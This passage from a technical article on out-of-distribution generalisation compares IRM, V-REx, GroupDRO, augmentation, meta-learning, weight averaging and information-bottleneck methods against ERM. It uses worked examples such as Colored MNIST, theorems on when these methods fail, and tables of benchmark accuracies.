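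With a finite λ, IRMv1 only approaches this solution. At λ = 10,000, the best weights are about 0.98 on X₁ and 0.12 on X₂. If the monitor's relation to the disease reverses, the mean squared error is about 12.6, compared with 10 for the invariant rule and 73.6 for the pooled rule.

A zero penalty doesn't always mean that the predictor is invariant. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute this to IRMv1 considering only rescalings of the predictor, which leaves one equation per domain. The original definition requires predictions to be right on average at every value of the features, but under IRMv1, overestimates for some inputs can cancel underestimates for others. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, construct a case where IRMv1 does worse than ERM in a new domain as a result.

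### What has to stay the same?

With the squared loss or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best prediction from a set of features is determined by the average label given those features. IRM's definition therefore amounts to requiring that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every domain where the value h occurs.

This condition is weaker than ICP's, which requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to be the same in every domain. Exposure in the monitor example meets IRM's condition but not ICP's, because the average severity at a given exposure is the same across domains while the spread around it changes. IRM can therefore handle domains with different amounts of label noise, but its condition doesn't guarantee reliable estimates of uncertainty. An interval that contains the true severity 95 per cent of the time extends 6.2 units either side of the prediction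 in the first training domain and 8.8 in the second.

In classification the two requirements coincide. If the label is 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's original authors, restates the idea as a requirement that the label be independent of the domain, given the features.

Both versions compare domains only at feature values that occur in more than one domain. If the features reveal which hospital an image came from, no feature value occurs in two hospitals, so the condition holds trivially, however the features relate to the label.

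Alignment methods place their conditions on different distributions than IRM does, so they can accept features that IRM rejects, and vice versa. The table applies the three conditions to examples from earlier sections.

| Feature | Same distribution overall (DANN) | Same distribution within each class (CDANN) | Same average label given the feature (IRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, when one hospital has more older patients | No | No | Yes |
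| Exposure X₁ | No | No | Yes |
| Cough, when pneumonia becomes more common | No | Yes | No |
| Monitor reading X₂ | No | Yes | No |

The third row shows that IRM's condition can be the wrong one. Cough helps predict pneumonia in both periods, but IRM would reject it as unstable because a coughing patient is more likely to have pneumonia during an outbreak. Only the probability of pneumonia given a cough needs adjusting between periods. Under label shift, even a constant representation fails IRM's condition, because the average label differs between domains.

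### V-REx: equal risk in every domain

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, called V-REx. It leaves the features alone and compares only the average losses:

minimise over f: Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)),

where m is the number of training domains and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0 this is again ERM. With a large β, the risks must be nearly equal, even if that means raising the risk in the easiest domain. The reasoning is that a model which relies on an environmental feature will do better in the domains where that feature is more informative, so unequal risks are a sign of such reliance.

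This requires an extra assumption, that the invariant rule itself has about the same risk in every domain. The monitor example shows what happens when it doesn't. For a rule aX₁ + bX₂, the risk is

(1 − a − b)² · Var(X₁) + (1 − b)² · Var(U) + b² · Var(V),

where U is the noise in the severity and V the noise in the monitor. Var(X₁) and Var(U) differ between the training domains, so the risks are equal only if the first two terms vanish. That requires a = 0 and b = 1, which is the rule "predict the monitor reading". Its risk is exactly 1 in both domains, while the risk of "predict X₁" is 10 in one and 20 in the other. A strong V-REx penalty therefore selects the feature that IRM removes. If the monitor's relation to the disease reverses, the error of this rule is 81, which is even higher than the pooled rule's.

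*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows, for a model of this form, that the outcome depends on which noise varies. If only the monitor's noise differed between the domains, b would have to be 0 for the risks to be equal, and V-REx would select "predict X₁". If Var(U) and Var(V) both differed, no rule would have equal risks.

Risks can also differ between hospitals because some see more patients who are hard to diagnose. Suppose a rule is wrong for 10 per cent of younger patients and 30 per cent of older ones at every hospital. Its error rate is 20 per cent where half the patients are older, and 28 per cent where nine tenths are. V-REx penalises this difference, even though the error rate within each age group is the same at every hospital. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) addresses this by weighting the examples before comparing risks.

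### Colored MNIST

The best-known experiment on these methods is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. They labelled handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and those from 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped a random 25 per cent of the labels, so that no rule based on shape alone could be right more than 75 per cent of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the resulting label for 80 per cent of images in one training domain, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test domain.

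A model that uses only colour is therefore right 85 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks with ERM and IRMv1, and a third with ERM on greyscale images. The V-REx result comes from *Risk Extrapolation*.

| Accuracy (%) | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
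| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule without colour | 75 | 75 |

ERM relied mainly on colour. IRMv1 removed most of that reliance, but its accuracy still fell by about 4 points in the test domain. The greyscale model's accuracy hardly changed.

Kamath and colleagues explain the result with a version in which the label and the only two inputs, shape and colour, each equal 1 or −1. In every domain, the average label is 0.5 for one shape and −0.5 for the other. Given the colour, the average label is ±0.6 in one training domain and ±0.8 in the other, and its sign reverses in the test domain, so only shape meets IRM's condition. In the test domain, half the mean squared error is 0.985 for ERM and 0.375 for IRM. Always predicting 0 would give 0.5, so ERM's rule does worse than ignoring the inputs.

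Colored MNIST suits several methods. The label noise is the same in every domain, as V-REx requires. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional alignment could in principle solve the task too, because the shapes and label frequencies don't change between domains. The experiment therefore shows that IRMv1 can remove an unstable feature, but gives little reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

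*Risk Extrapolation* tested V-REx and IRM on harder variants, in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between the training domains. V-REx was more accurate in all three. The researchers tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance to check that poor settings didn't explain the difference. At some of the strongest levels, no combination brought IRM above chance. V-REx was also hard to tune, as it beat chance in only 2 to 24 per cent of trials, depending on the variant.

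Choosing the settings was also a problem for the original task. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* marks some of its Colored MNIST accuracies as obtained by tuning on the test domain, which is impossible in a real deployment. Tuning on held-out data from the training domains favours models that use colour, because colour improves accuracy in those domains. When researchers chose settings this way in DomainBed, which uses each of the three domains as the test domain in turn, ERM averaged 52.0 per cent, IRM 51.8 and V-REx 52.1. In 2026, Lopez-Paz wrote that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM "was limited".

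### What must be true for these methods to work?

- **An invariant feature exists.** Some function of the input must have the same relation to the label in every domain. Disagreement between annotators, for example, can rule this out.
- **It predicts well enough.** Shape allows at most 75 per cent accuracy in Colored MNIST. In the monitor example, the invariant rule is far less accurate than the pooled rule when nothing changes.
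- **The training domains expose the other features.** *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, calls it crucial that spurious correlations vary across the training domains. If colour had agreed with the label for 85 per cent of images in both training domains of Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour would have satisfied both IRM and V-REx, and would have been more accurate than one based on shape.
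- **The invariance persists.** The relation between the feature and the label must also hold in the deployment domain. If a new group of annotators drew the line between the two classes at 6 instead of 5, shape would lose its old relation to the label, and nothing in the training domains would have given any warning.

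## What do robust optimisation, data augmentation and weight averaging assume?

Alignment, IRM and V-REx all penalise some difference between the training domains. Robust optimisation instead changes how much each domain counts, data augmentation changes which inputs the model trains on, and weight averaging changes how the final weights are computed from the training run. The assumptions these three methods make about the new domain are easier to overlook because they are not explicit in the training objective.

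### Robust optimisation

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (GroupDRO) replaces ERM's average with a maximum:

minimise over f: max Rₑ(f) over the training domains e.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, show that minimising the largest training-domain risk is the same as minimising the worst risk over all mixtures of the training domains. A mixture that draws a share qₑ of its examples from each domain e has risk Σₑ qₑRₑ(f). This is a weighted average of the domains' risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For example, a rule that is wrong for at most 10 per cent of patients at each of three hospitals is wrong for at most 10 per cent of any mixture of their patients, but it could be wrong more often at a fourth hospital with different monitors.

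In any mixture of Colored MNIST's two training domains, a rule based on colour is right at least 80 per cent of the time, while one based on shape is right at most 75 per cent of the time. GroupDRO's objective therefore favours colour over shape. Adding a third training domain, in which colour agreed with only 20 per cent of the labels, would change this. In an equal mixture of this domain and the one with 80 per cent agreement, colour would not help predict the label, so no rule could be right more than 75 per cent of the time. The best rule based on shape achieves 75 per cent in every domain, so it would be the worst-case optimum.

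Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general limit. They allow each domain a baseline rₑ, which can stop a domain with noisy labels from dominating the maximum, and minimise the largest Rₑ(f) − rₑ. This is equivalent to the problem

minimise over f and t: t, subject to Rₑ(f) − rₑ ≤ t for every training domain e.

If the risks are differentiable and the constraints meet standard regularity conditions, there are multipliers λₑ ≥ 0 for which the solution satisfies

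Σₑ λₑ∇Rₑ(f) = 0 and Σₑ λₑ = 1.

The first equation means that f is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training losses. GroupDRO therefore does what ERM could do with the right domain weights, and it need not learn an invariant feature.

In the monitor example, the risk of any rule aX₁ + bX₂ is linear in σ² and never falls as σ² grows. Without baselines, GroupDRO therefore minimises the risk in the domain with σ² = 20. This puts a weight of 20/21 on the monitor reading, slightly more than the pooled rule's 15/16. If the monitor's relation to the disease reverses, its mean squared error is about 75.3, compared with 73.6 for the pooled rule. Baselines don't solve the problem, because with a linear risk, reweighting the domains has the same effect as choosing a single σ² between 10 and 20. The weight on the reading therefore stays between 10/11 and 20/21 whatever the baselines.

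GroupDRO can work well when the groups include the cases that matter. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by combining the label with a feature they expected to mislead the model. In Waterbirds, the groups were the four combinations of bird type and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. In MultiNLI, a language task, words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

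| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM, full training | GroupDRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | GroupDRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, GroupDRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. A large network can fit every training example, so the average loss and the highest group loss are both close to zero. Stopping early leaves some training errors, and the objective then affects which groups they fall in. Strong penalties on the size of the weights worked similarly for the two image tasks.

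The test data in these experiments came from the same groups as the training data. Kim and colleagues say GroupDRO is designed for this case, where the target contains the same subpopulations in different proportions. The results are worse when each group is a whole domain and the target is a new one. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) lists an average of 60.7 per cent for GroupDRO on five DomainBed collections, against 63.3 for ERM. Label noise is also a problem when one group has much more of it than the others, because the model either overfits that noise or ends up with unequal losses (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

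### Data augmentation

*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of the training inputs, such as recoloured or cropped pictures, and gives each copy the label of the original. This assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label, and whether that is true depends on the task. Vuong and colleagues point out that changing the colours in a picture of an animal is harmless, while changing the colours of a traffic light can turn "stop" into "go". A model trained on red and green lights with both labels learns to ignore the colour. Cropping a picture of a cow can cut out the cow and leave only pasture, still labelled "cow", which teaches the model to rely on the background.

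Data augmentation also assumes that the alterations cover the way the new domain differs. Randomly recolouring the digits in Colored MNIST would break the link between colour and label, and should work about as well as training on greyscale images. Rotating the digits would leave that link intact. To choose recolouring over rotation, someone has to know that colour is the unreliable feature.

Vuong and colleagues prove that, under strong conditions, augmentation is enough for domain generalisation. Under their other assumptions, a rule is optimal in every domain if it is optimal in every training domain and remains optimal after every transformation that preserves the invariant features. For classifying cows and camels, these transformations would include every change of background, lighting and camera.

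General-purpose augmentation may improve accuracy only on familiar domains. Cha and colleagues tested two such methods on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, raised in-domain accuracy from 96.6 to 97.3 per cent, while out-of-domain accuracy went from 85.3 to 84.8 per cent, a statistically insignificant change. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, raised in-domain accuracy to 97.6 per cent but lowered out-of-domain accuracy to 83.8 per cent.

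Generative models can produce new examples instead of altering old ones. But Cao, Wang and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) that a generator trained to imitate its source data can amplify spurious correlations. If 90 per cent of the cows in the data stand on grass, a faithful generator will produce more cows on grass. Their method steers generation towards features that predict the label consistently across groups of training data. It assumes covariate shift, so it does not address posterior drift.

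### Learning the transformation between domains

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) proposes learning the transformation from data. It assumes that domains differ through a function G, where G(x, e) is the input x as it would look in domain e. The problem is then to

minimise over f: R(f), subject to f(G(x, e)) = f(x) for every input x and domain e.

The true G is generally unknown. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes learning it with an image-translation network from the training domains of three datasets, including PACS and the hospital tissue images in Camelyon17. Such a network can learn how tissue stains differ between the training hospitals, but if a new hospital's scanner blurs its images, the training data contain no example of that change.

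The learned transformation may also alter the label. Suppose 50 per cent of the images from hospital A show a tumour, and 90 per cent of those from hospital B. To make the distribution of A's images match B's exactly, a translator would have to add tumours to at least 40 per cent of A's images. The constraint would then require the classifier to give the same answer for those images with and without the tumour. Label shift is therefore a problem here for much the same reason as in alignment, unless the translator preserves the diagnosis.

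### Meta-learning

Meta-learning methods simulate the move to a new domain during training. MLDG, a well-known example, splits the training domains into two sets at each step. It calculates the weights that would result from an ordinary training step on one set, measures their loss on the other set, and updates the model to reduce both losses. This favours updates that help on both sets. The method assumes that the held-out training domains differ from the rest in the same way as the future domain will. In the monitor example, relying on the reading X₂ lowers the loss in both training domains, so holding one out cannot reveal a reversal in a new domain. Cha and colleagues list an average of 63.6 per cent for MLDG, only 0.3 points above ERM.

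### How weight averaging works

Cha and colleagues' own method, *stochastic weight averaging densely* (SWAD), keeps the ERM objective and changes only which weights the final model uses:

1. Train with ERM, and track the loss on held-out data from the training domains.
2. When that loss stops falling, start collecting the model's weights after every update.
3. Stop collecting when the loss has stayed well above its level at the start of the collection. The margin was 20 or 30 per cent in their experiments.
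4. Average the collected weights and use the resulting network.

The method is closely related to an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several networks. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why. Let θ̄ be the average of the weights θ₁, …, θ_M. If these are all close to θ̄, the prediction of the m-th network is approximately

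f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄)·(θₘ − θ̄).

The differences θₘ − θ̄ sum to zero, so the networks' average prediction is approximately f(θ̄), the prediction of the weight-averaged network. Weight averaging therefore approximates an ensemble but requires running only one network.

### Why does averaging help?

Cha and colleagues attribute the improvement to *flat minima*, which are regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss. They prove that the risk on the target is at most the sum of three terms:

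- the largest training loss within a given distance of the chosen weights
- a measure of how far the target's inputs differ from those of the training domains
- a term that depends on the sample size and the complexity of the model.

A flat minimum keeps the first term small, but it does not reduce the difference between domains. The theorem also assumes that the correct label for a given input is the same in every domain.

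Ramé and colleagues also question whether flatness explains the results. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for flat minima directly. In their OfficeHome experiment, it found minima about as flat as those from weight averaging, but its OOD accuracy was lower. Combining SAM with weight averaging gave still flatter minima without improving accuracy. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites evidence both for and against a link between flatness and generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found in large-scale experiments that sharper minima can coincide with better generalisation and robustness.

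The alternative that Ramé and colleagues propose starts from the differences between training runs. Two networks can agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data constrain them less. For the squared loss, the expected error of an average of M networks is approximately

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance.

The bias is the gap between the label and the mean prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much single runs scatter around that mean, and the covariance measures how much different runs deviate from it together. If the variance is 4 and the covariance is 1, averaging 20 networks reduces the combined contribution of variance and covariance to the error from 4 to 1.15, but leaves the bias unchanged.

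Their experiments support this account. On the same five DomainBed collections, their own run of ERM gave 64.6 per cent accuracy, averaging the weights of 20 networks gave 66.8, and averaging the same networks' predictions gave 67.1. Averaging predictions does not move any network to a flatter minimum, so most of the gain seems possible without flatness.

Vuong and colleagues offer a related explanation. Each network needs only enough features to predict well in the training domains, so it may not use others that would help in other domains. One network might recognise cows by their horns and another by their legs. Together they can handle pictures where the horns or the legs are hidden. Vuong and colleagues present this as an intuition and do not prove that averaging works this way.

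Averaging may also help by combining more of the unreliable features. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a brown dog on grass, where the training data link brown fur with camels and grass with cows. One network uses shape and background, and scores the picture 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cow. The other uses shape and fur, and scores it 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for camel. Both are wrong, but their average is correct, with 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel. Lin, Tan and colleagues found many such cases when averaging the weights of a pretrained image model and a fine-tuned version of it.

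This works only if the unreliable features point to different wrong answers. If the dog had the dotted fur that the training data link with cows, both networks would score "cow" at 0.6, and so would their average.

### What does it mean that averaging gives the most reliable gain?

Vuong and colleagues compared SWAD alone with SWAD plus penalties, and Cha and colleagues added CORAL to SWAD. The table separates DomainNet from the other four collections because DomainNet accounts for most of the losses.

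| Accuracy (%) | DomainNet | Average of the other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.9 | 68.9 | 63.3 |
| SWAD | 46.5 | 72.0 | 66.9 |
| SWAD + IRM | 39.9 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| SWAD + V-REx | 40.0 | 70.9 | 64.7 |
| SWAD + DANN | 45.7 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| SWAD + CDANN | 45.7 | 72.0 | 66.8 |
| SWAD + CORAL | 46.8 | 72.4 | 67.3 |

Vuong and colleagues report an average of 64.9 for SWAD with V-REx, but their five accuracies average 64.7. SWAD's 3.6-point lead over ERM is partly due to longer training. Cha and colleagues trained SWAD on DomainNet for three times as long as earlier experiments had trained ERM. When they reran ERM with the longer training, its average rose to 64.2, which reduces SWAD's lead to 2.7 points.

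Adding IRM, V-REx, DANN or CDANN to SWAD brings no improvement on average. Adding CORAL brings 0.4 points, and adding Vuong and colleagues' SRA brings 1.0. Alignment can therefore still help a little, but these gains are smaller than the gain from weight averaging.

Ramé and colleagues note that the shifts in these five collections are mainly changes in the inputs, so the results on them don't show that invariance is unimportant. Under such shifts, disagreement between training runs is a large source of error, and averaging reduces it without discarding any features. A penalty can remove useful features along with harmful ones, or make training harder. SWAD's success thus suggests that ERM already learns many features that carry over to the new domains.

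Averaging still depends on the stability assumption, because it can't correct an error that all the networks share. Ramé and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST with the reversed colours as the test domain. Averaging the weights of 20 networks gave 10.6 per cent accuracy. IRM reached 58.5 per cent, but only when it used labelled data from the test domain to choose its settings. Without that data, it also scored about 10 per cent. In the monitor example, every ERM run with enough data approaches the same pooled rule, so averaging the runs doesn't change the error after a reversal.

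## When do these methods provably do no better than ERM?

In the monitor example, IRM needed only two training domains to find the invariant rule because the monitor reading was the only environmental feature. Pictures and medical records contain many more features that can vary. Several theorems describe cases where, with many such features, IRM and related methods learn the same rule as ERM or a worse one. Other theorems show that no method can do much better than ERM under certain kinds of shift.

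### Too few training domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with two groups of features. The label y is 1 or −1, and each group follows a normal distribution that depends on the label:

- The invariant features have mean y·m, where m and the variance are the same in every domain.
- The environmental features have mean y·μₑ, where μₑ and the variance depend on the domain e.

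The input mixes these features without losing information, as the pixels of an image might. Every domain supplies unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective and not from sampling error. Let E be the number of training domains and d_e the number of environmental features. If the mixing is linear, IRM's success depends on which of the two is larger:

- If E > d_e, then under mild conditions every informative linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint uses only the invariant features.
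- If E ≤ d_e and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some representation that also uses environmental features satisfies the constraint. Its training risk is lower than that of the best invariant rule, so IRM prefers it.

This threshold is hard to meet. An experiment on PACS trains on three domains and tests on the fourth, so the guarantee would cover at most two environmental features. With 100 environmental features and five domains, the representation in the second case can keep 96 environmental directions. Arjovsky and colleagues' original theorem requires even more domains: about 100 for 10 invariant and 90 environmental features, compared with 91 here.

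A case with two environmental features Z₁ and Z₂ shows what goes wrong. Suppose both have variance 1, the two labels are equally common, and the means are μ₁ = (1, 0) in the first training domain and μ₂ = (0, 1) in the second. Z₁ is informative only in the first domain and Z₂ only in the second, so each is visibly unstable. But consider the combination

S = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2.

In both domains, S has variance 1 and mean 0.71 for label 1 and −0.71 for the other label, so predicting the label from the sign of S is right 76 per cent of the time. In a new domain with mean (−1, −1), S has mean −1.41 for label 1, and the same rule is right only 8 per cent of the time.

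ERM finds this combination too. On the pooled data, the odds of label 1 against label −1 are

(e^Z₁ + e^Z₂) / (e^−Z₁ + e^−Z₂) = e^(Z₁ + Z₂),

so the best pooled rule depends on Z₁ and Z₂ only through their sum. Now add an invariant feature with mean 0.5·y and variance 1. ERM combines it with S, and the table compares the result with the two simpler rules.

| Accuracy (%) | Training domains | Domain with mean (−1, −1) |
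|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 69 | 69 |
| S only | 76 | 8 |
| Both, as ERM chooses | 81 | 19 |

IRM gives exactly the same rule as ERM, because ERM's rule already satisfies IRM's constraint and no rule has a lower average risk. The other methods don't exclude this rule either. S has the same distribution in both domains, overall and within each class, so the rule is compatible with DANN and CDANN. Its risks are equal in the two domains, so V-REx's penalty is zero and GroupDRO can't lower the larger risk. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their theorems to several alternatives to IRM, including V-REx.

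A third domain would help if it changed the mean of S. With mean (1, 1), the environmental features would be more informative, not reversed, but S would have mean 1.41 in that domain. No combination of Z₁ and Z₂ would then relate to the label in the same way in all three domains, so IRM would have to drop both. With mean (0.5, 0.5), S would still have mean 0.71, and the third domain would not help. Only domains that differ in a new direction therefore count towards the threshold.

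### Nonlinear models can hide their reliance on environmental features

A flexible nonlinear model can keep IRMv1's penalty low while still using environmental features, even when there are more domains than environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing such a model. In each training domain, the environmental features cluster around one point per label, and the construction places a ball around each of these points. The model uses only the invariant features for inputs inside a ball and every feature, as ERM would, for all others.

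Suppose there are three training domains and 1,000 environmental features, each with variance 1. By their bound, balls with a radius of about 39 miss fewer than one in ten trillion training inputs. The model is then practically indistinguishable from the invariant rule on the training data, and its penalty is close to zero. Now suppose a new domain's environmental features cluster around a point 45 units from the centre of every ball, which is about the distance between two random points from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. Fewer than one in 100 million of the new inputs fall inside a ball, so the model behaves like ERM on nearly all of them. If the relation between the environmental features and the label has reversed strongly enough, the model's error rate can exceed 97 per cent.

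The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Galstyan and colleagues observed networks memorising the colours of each training domain, so this can happen in practice.

### What IRMv1's penalty leaves out

IRMv1 can also fail on a problem with one invariant feature, one environmental feature and any number of domains. Kamath and colleagues show this with a small change to their simplified Colored MNIST, where shape, colour and label are each 1 or −1. Shape now disagrees with the label in 10 per cent of cases instead of 25. The share of cases in which colour disagrees with the label, β, is 20 per cent in one training domain, 25 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test domain.

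By symmetry, two numbers describe the rules that matter. The rule predicts a when shape and colour are both 1, and b when shape is 1 and colour is −1. For the opposite inputs it predicts −a and −b. With the squared loss, IRMv1's penalty is zero in a domain if

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β. If they are equal for two values of β, the parts that multiply β must match, and so must the parts that don't:

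- (b − a)(0.8(a + b) − 1) = 0
- 0.9a² + 0.1b² = 0.9a − 0.1b

The first equation holds if a = b, which means ignoring colour, or if a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the second equation gives a = 0 or a = 0.8, and 0.8 is the correct invariant rule. If a + b = 1.25, the second equation gives 0.956 and 0.294 for a and b, in either order. These last two solutions depend on colour, but their penalty is zero for every β, so adding more domains of this kind cannot rule them out. IRM's original definition rules them out because it requires that, for each predicted value, the average label is the same in every domain.

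With a very strong penalty, IRMv1 selects the one of the four solutions with the lowest training loss, a = 0.956 and b = 0.294. The table gives half the mean squared error of each rule.

| Rule | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original definition | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
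| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss, but it is just as accurate. The first three rules all give predictions with the same sign as the shape, so each picks the right label 90 per cent of the time in every domain. IRMv1's higher loss comes from errors in how confident its predictions are.

Repeating the calculation for other noise levels shows that the extra solutions exist only if the invariant feature, shape, is reliable enough to disagree with the label in less than about 14.6 per cent of cases. In the original Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label in 25 per cent of cases, so IRMv1 finds the right rule there.

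Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on both versions, with 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original problem. On the version with 10 per cent noise, the two methods did about equally well. The networks did not fully reproduce IRMv1's disadvantage, but it was more visible when the network processed shape and colour separately.

The same paper also describes IRM's exact constraint as fragile when data are limited. In one test with three domains, shape predicted the wrong label 25 per cent of the time in each domain, while colour did so 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The test imitated sampling error by changing each of these rates by at most half a percentage point. The only rule that then satisfied the constraint, in the form IRMv1 approximates, was to predict 0 for every input. A moderate penalty can tolerate such errors,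 but strengthening it does not always help.

The other problem also affects the original definition. Two features can each have a stable relation to the label, but one may become uninformative more often in new domains. In Kamath and colleagues' example, one feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The other gives a slightly lower loss in the training domains, so IRM selects it, but its loss rises to almost 0.5 in other domains, which is no better than always predicting 0.

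### When invariant features already determine the label

In Colored MNIST, colour depends on the label after noise has been added, so it carries information about the label that shape lacks. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the invariant features *partially informative* in such cases. They are *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once the invariant features are known. Invariant features are usually fully informative when people label pictures, because someone who can see a cow doesn't need to look at the grass. A blurred picture is an exception, since the labeller may have to guess from the background.

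IRM has an advantage over ERM in Colored MNIST because the best rule for the training domains uses colour, and only IRM's constraint excludes that rule. With fully informative features, the constraint no longer conflicts with the best rule for the training domains, so IRM can lose its advantage.

A simplified version of the cows and camels example shows why. Let the shape be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let the ground be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The ground matches the animal in most pictures, to a degree that varies between domains. Consider the rule

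predict "cow" if shape + 0.5 × ground > 0.75.

A cow on sand scores 1 and a camel on grass scores 0.5, so the rule is right on every training picture. Since its error rate is zero in each domain, no other last layer can do better, and the rule satisfies IRM's constraint. The rule that uses shape alone also satisfies it, and neither ERM nor IRM favours either rule. If a new domain has unusually lush grass with a ground value of 2, a camel there scores 1 and the first rule misclassifies it as a cow. More training domains with ground values of 0 and 1 would not reveal this error.

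Ahuja and colleagues generalise this example to linear classification, using the error rate as the loss. Their results depend on the *support* of the features, meaning the set of values that occur. They assume that the invariant features are fully informative and leave a gap between the classes, and that all features stay within a bounded range in training. There are then three cases:

- **Every combination of feature values in the new domain also occurs in training.** ERM and IRM both reach the lowest possible error, even if they use environmental features.
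- **The invariant features stay within their training support, but the environmental features do not.** ERM and IRM both fail to guarantee the lowest possible error.
- **The invariant features can also leave their training support.** No algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error.

IRM has no guaranteed advantage over ERM in any of these cases. The first case requires full informativeness, meaning that spurious features add no information about the label once the invariant features are known. Colored MNIST violates this requirement because colour adds information about the label beyond what shape provides. ERM therefore fails on it, even though the training data contain every combination of shape, colour and label.

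For the third case, suppose there are two invariant features, and the training examples lie at (1, 1) for one class and (−1, −1) for the other. The rules "the first feature is positive" and "the second feature is positive" both classify every training example correctly, but they assign (2, −1) to different classes. Many boundaries can separate the training classes because there is a gap between them. Linear regression avoids this problem because enough varied points determine the slope.

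### What does the information bottleneck add?

Ahuja and colleagues address the second case with an *information bottleneck*, a penalty that favours representations that carry as little information as possible while still predicting well. If the ground matches the animal in 90 per cent of pictures, shape and ground together carry about 1.47 bits, while shape alone carries 1 bit. Either is enough to predict perfectly in training, so the bottleneck selects shape alone. In practice, the method penalises the variance of the model's output, because variance is easier to compute and limits how much information the output can carry.

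Adding this penalty to ERM gives IB-ERM, and adding it to IRM gives IB-IRM. Under further conditions, both solve the fully informative case even if the environmental features move outside their training support. IB-ERM fails in a partially informative regression problem because the environmental feature can be the most compact predictor. IRM and IB-IRM succeed there if there are enough domains. In theory, IB-IRM is the only one of the four methods that works in both settings.

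The experiments support this only in part. The table shows error rates on two artificial classification tasks.

| Error rate (%) | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative, 3 domains | 42 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully informative, 6 domains | 37 | 46 | 2 | 43 |
| Partially informative, 3 domains | 48 | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| Partially informative, 6 domains | 33 | 14 | 26 | 19 |

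IB-ERM nearly solves the first task with either three or six domains. IB-IRM solves it with three but does worse than ERM with six, even though the theory covers both cases. On the second task, no method does much better than chance with three domains, and the methods that include IRM's penalty do best with six.

The bottleneck can also discard features that a classifier needs in a new domain. If both the horns and the legs identify a cow in every training picture, a compact representation needs only one of them, and it may keep the one missing from sketches. Vuong and colleagues tested this on PACS by increasing the strength of the bottleneck.

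| Accuracy (%) by test domain | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 | 89.8 | 82.4 | 97.7 | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| Strength 10 | 87.9 | 82.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| Strength 100 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 97.5 | 44.1 | 75.8 |

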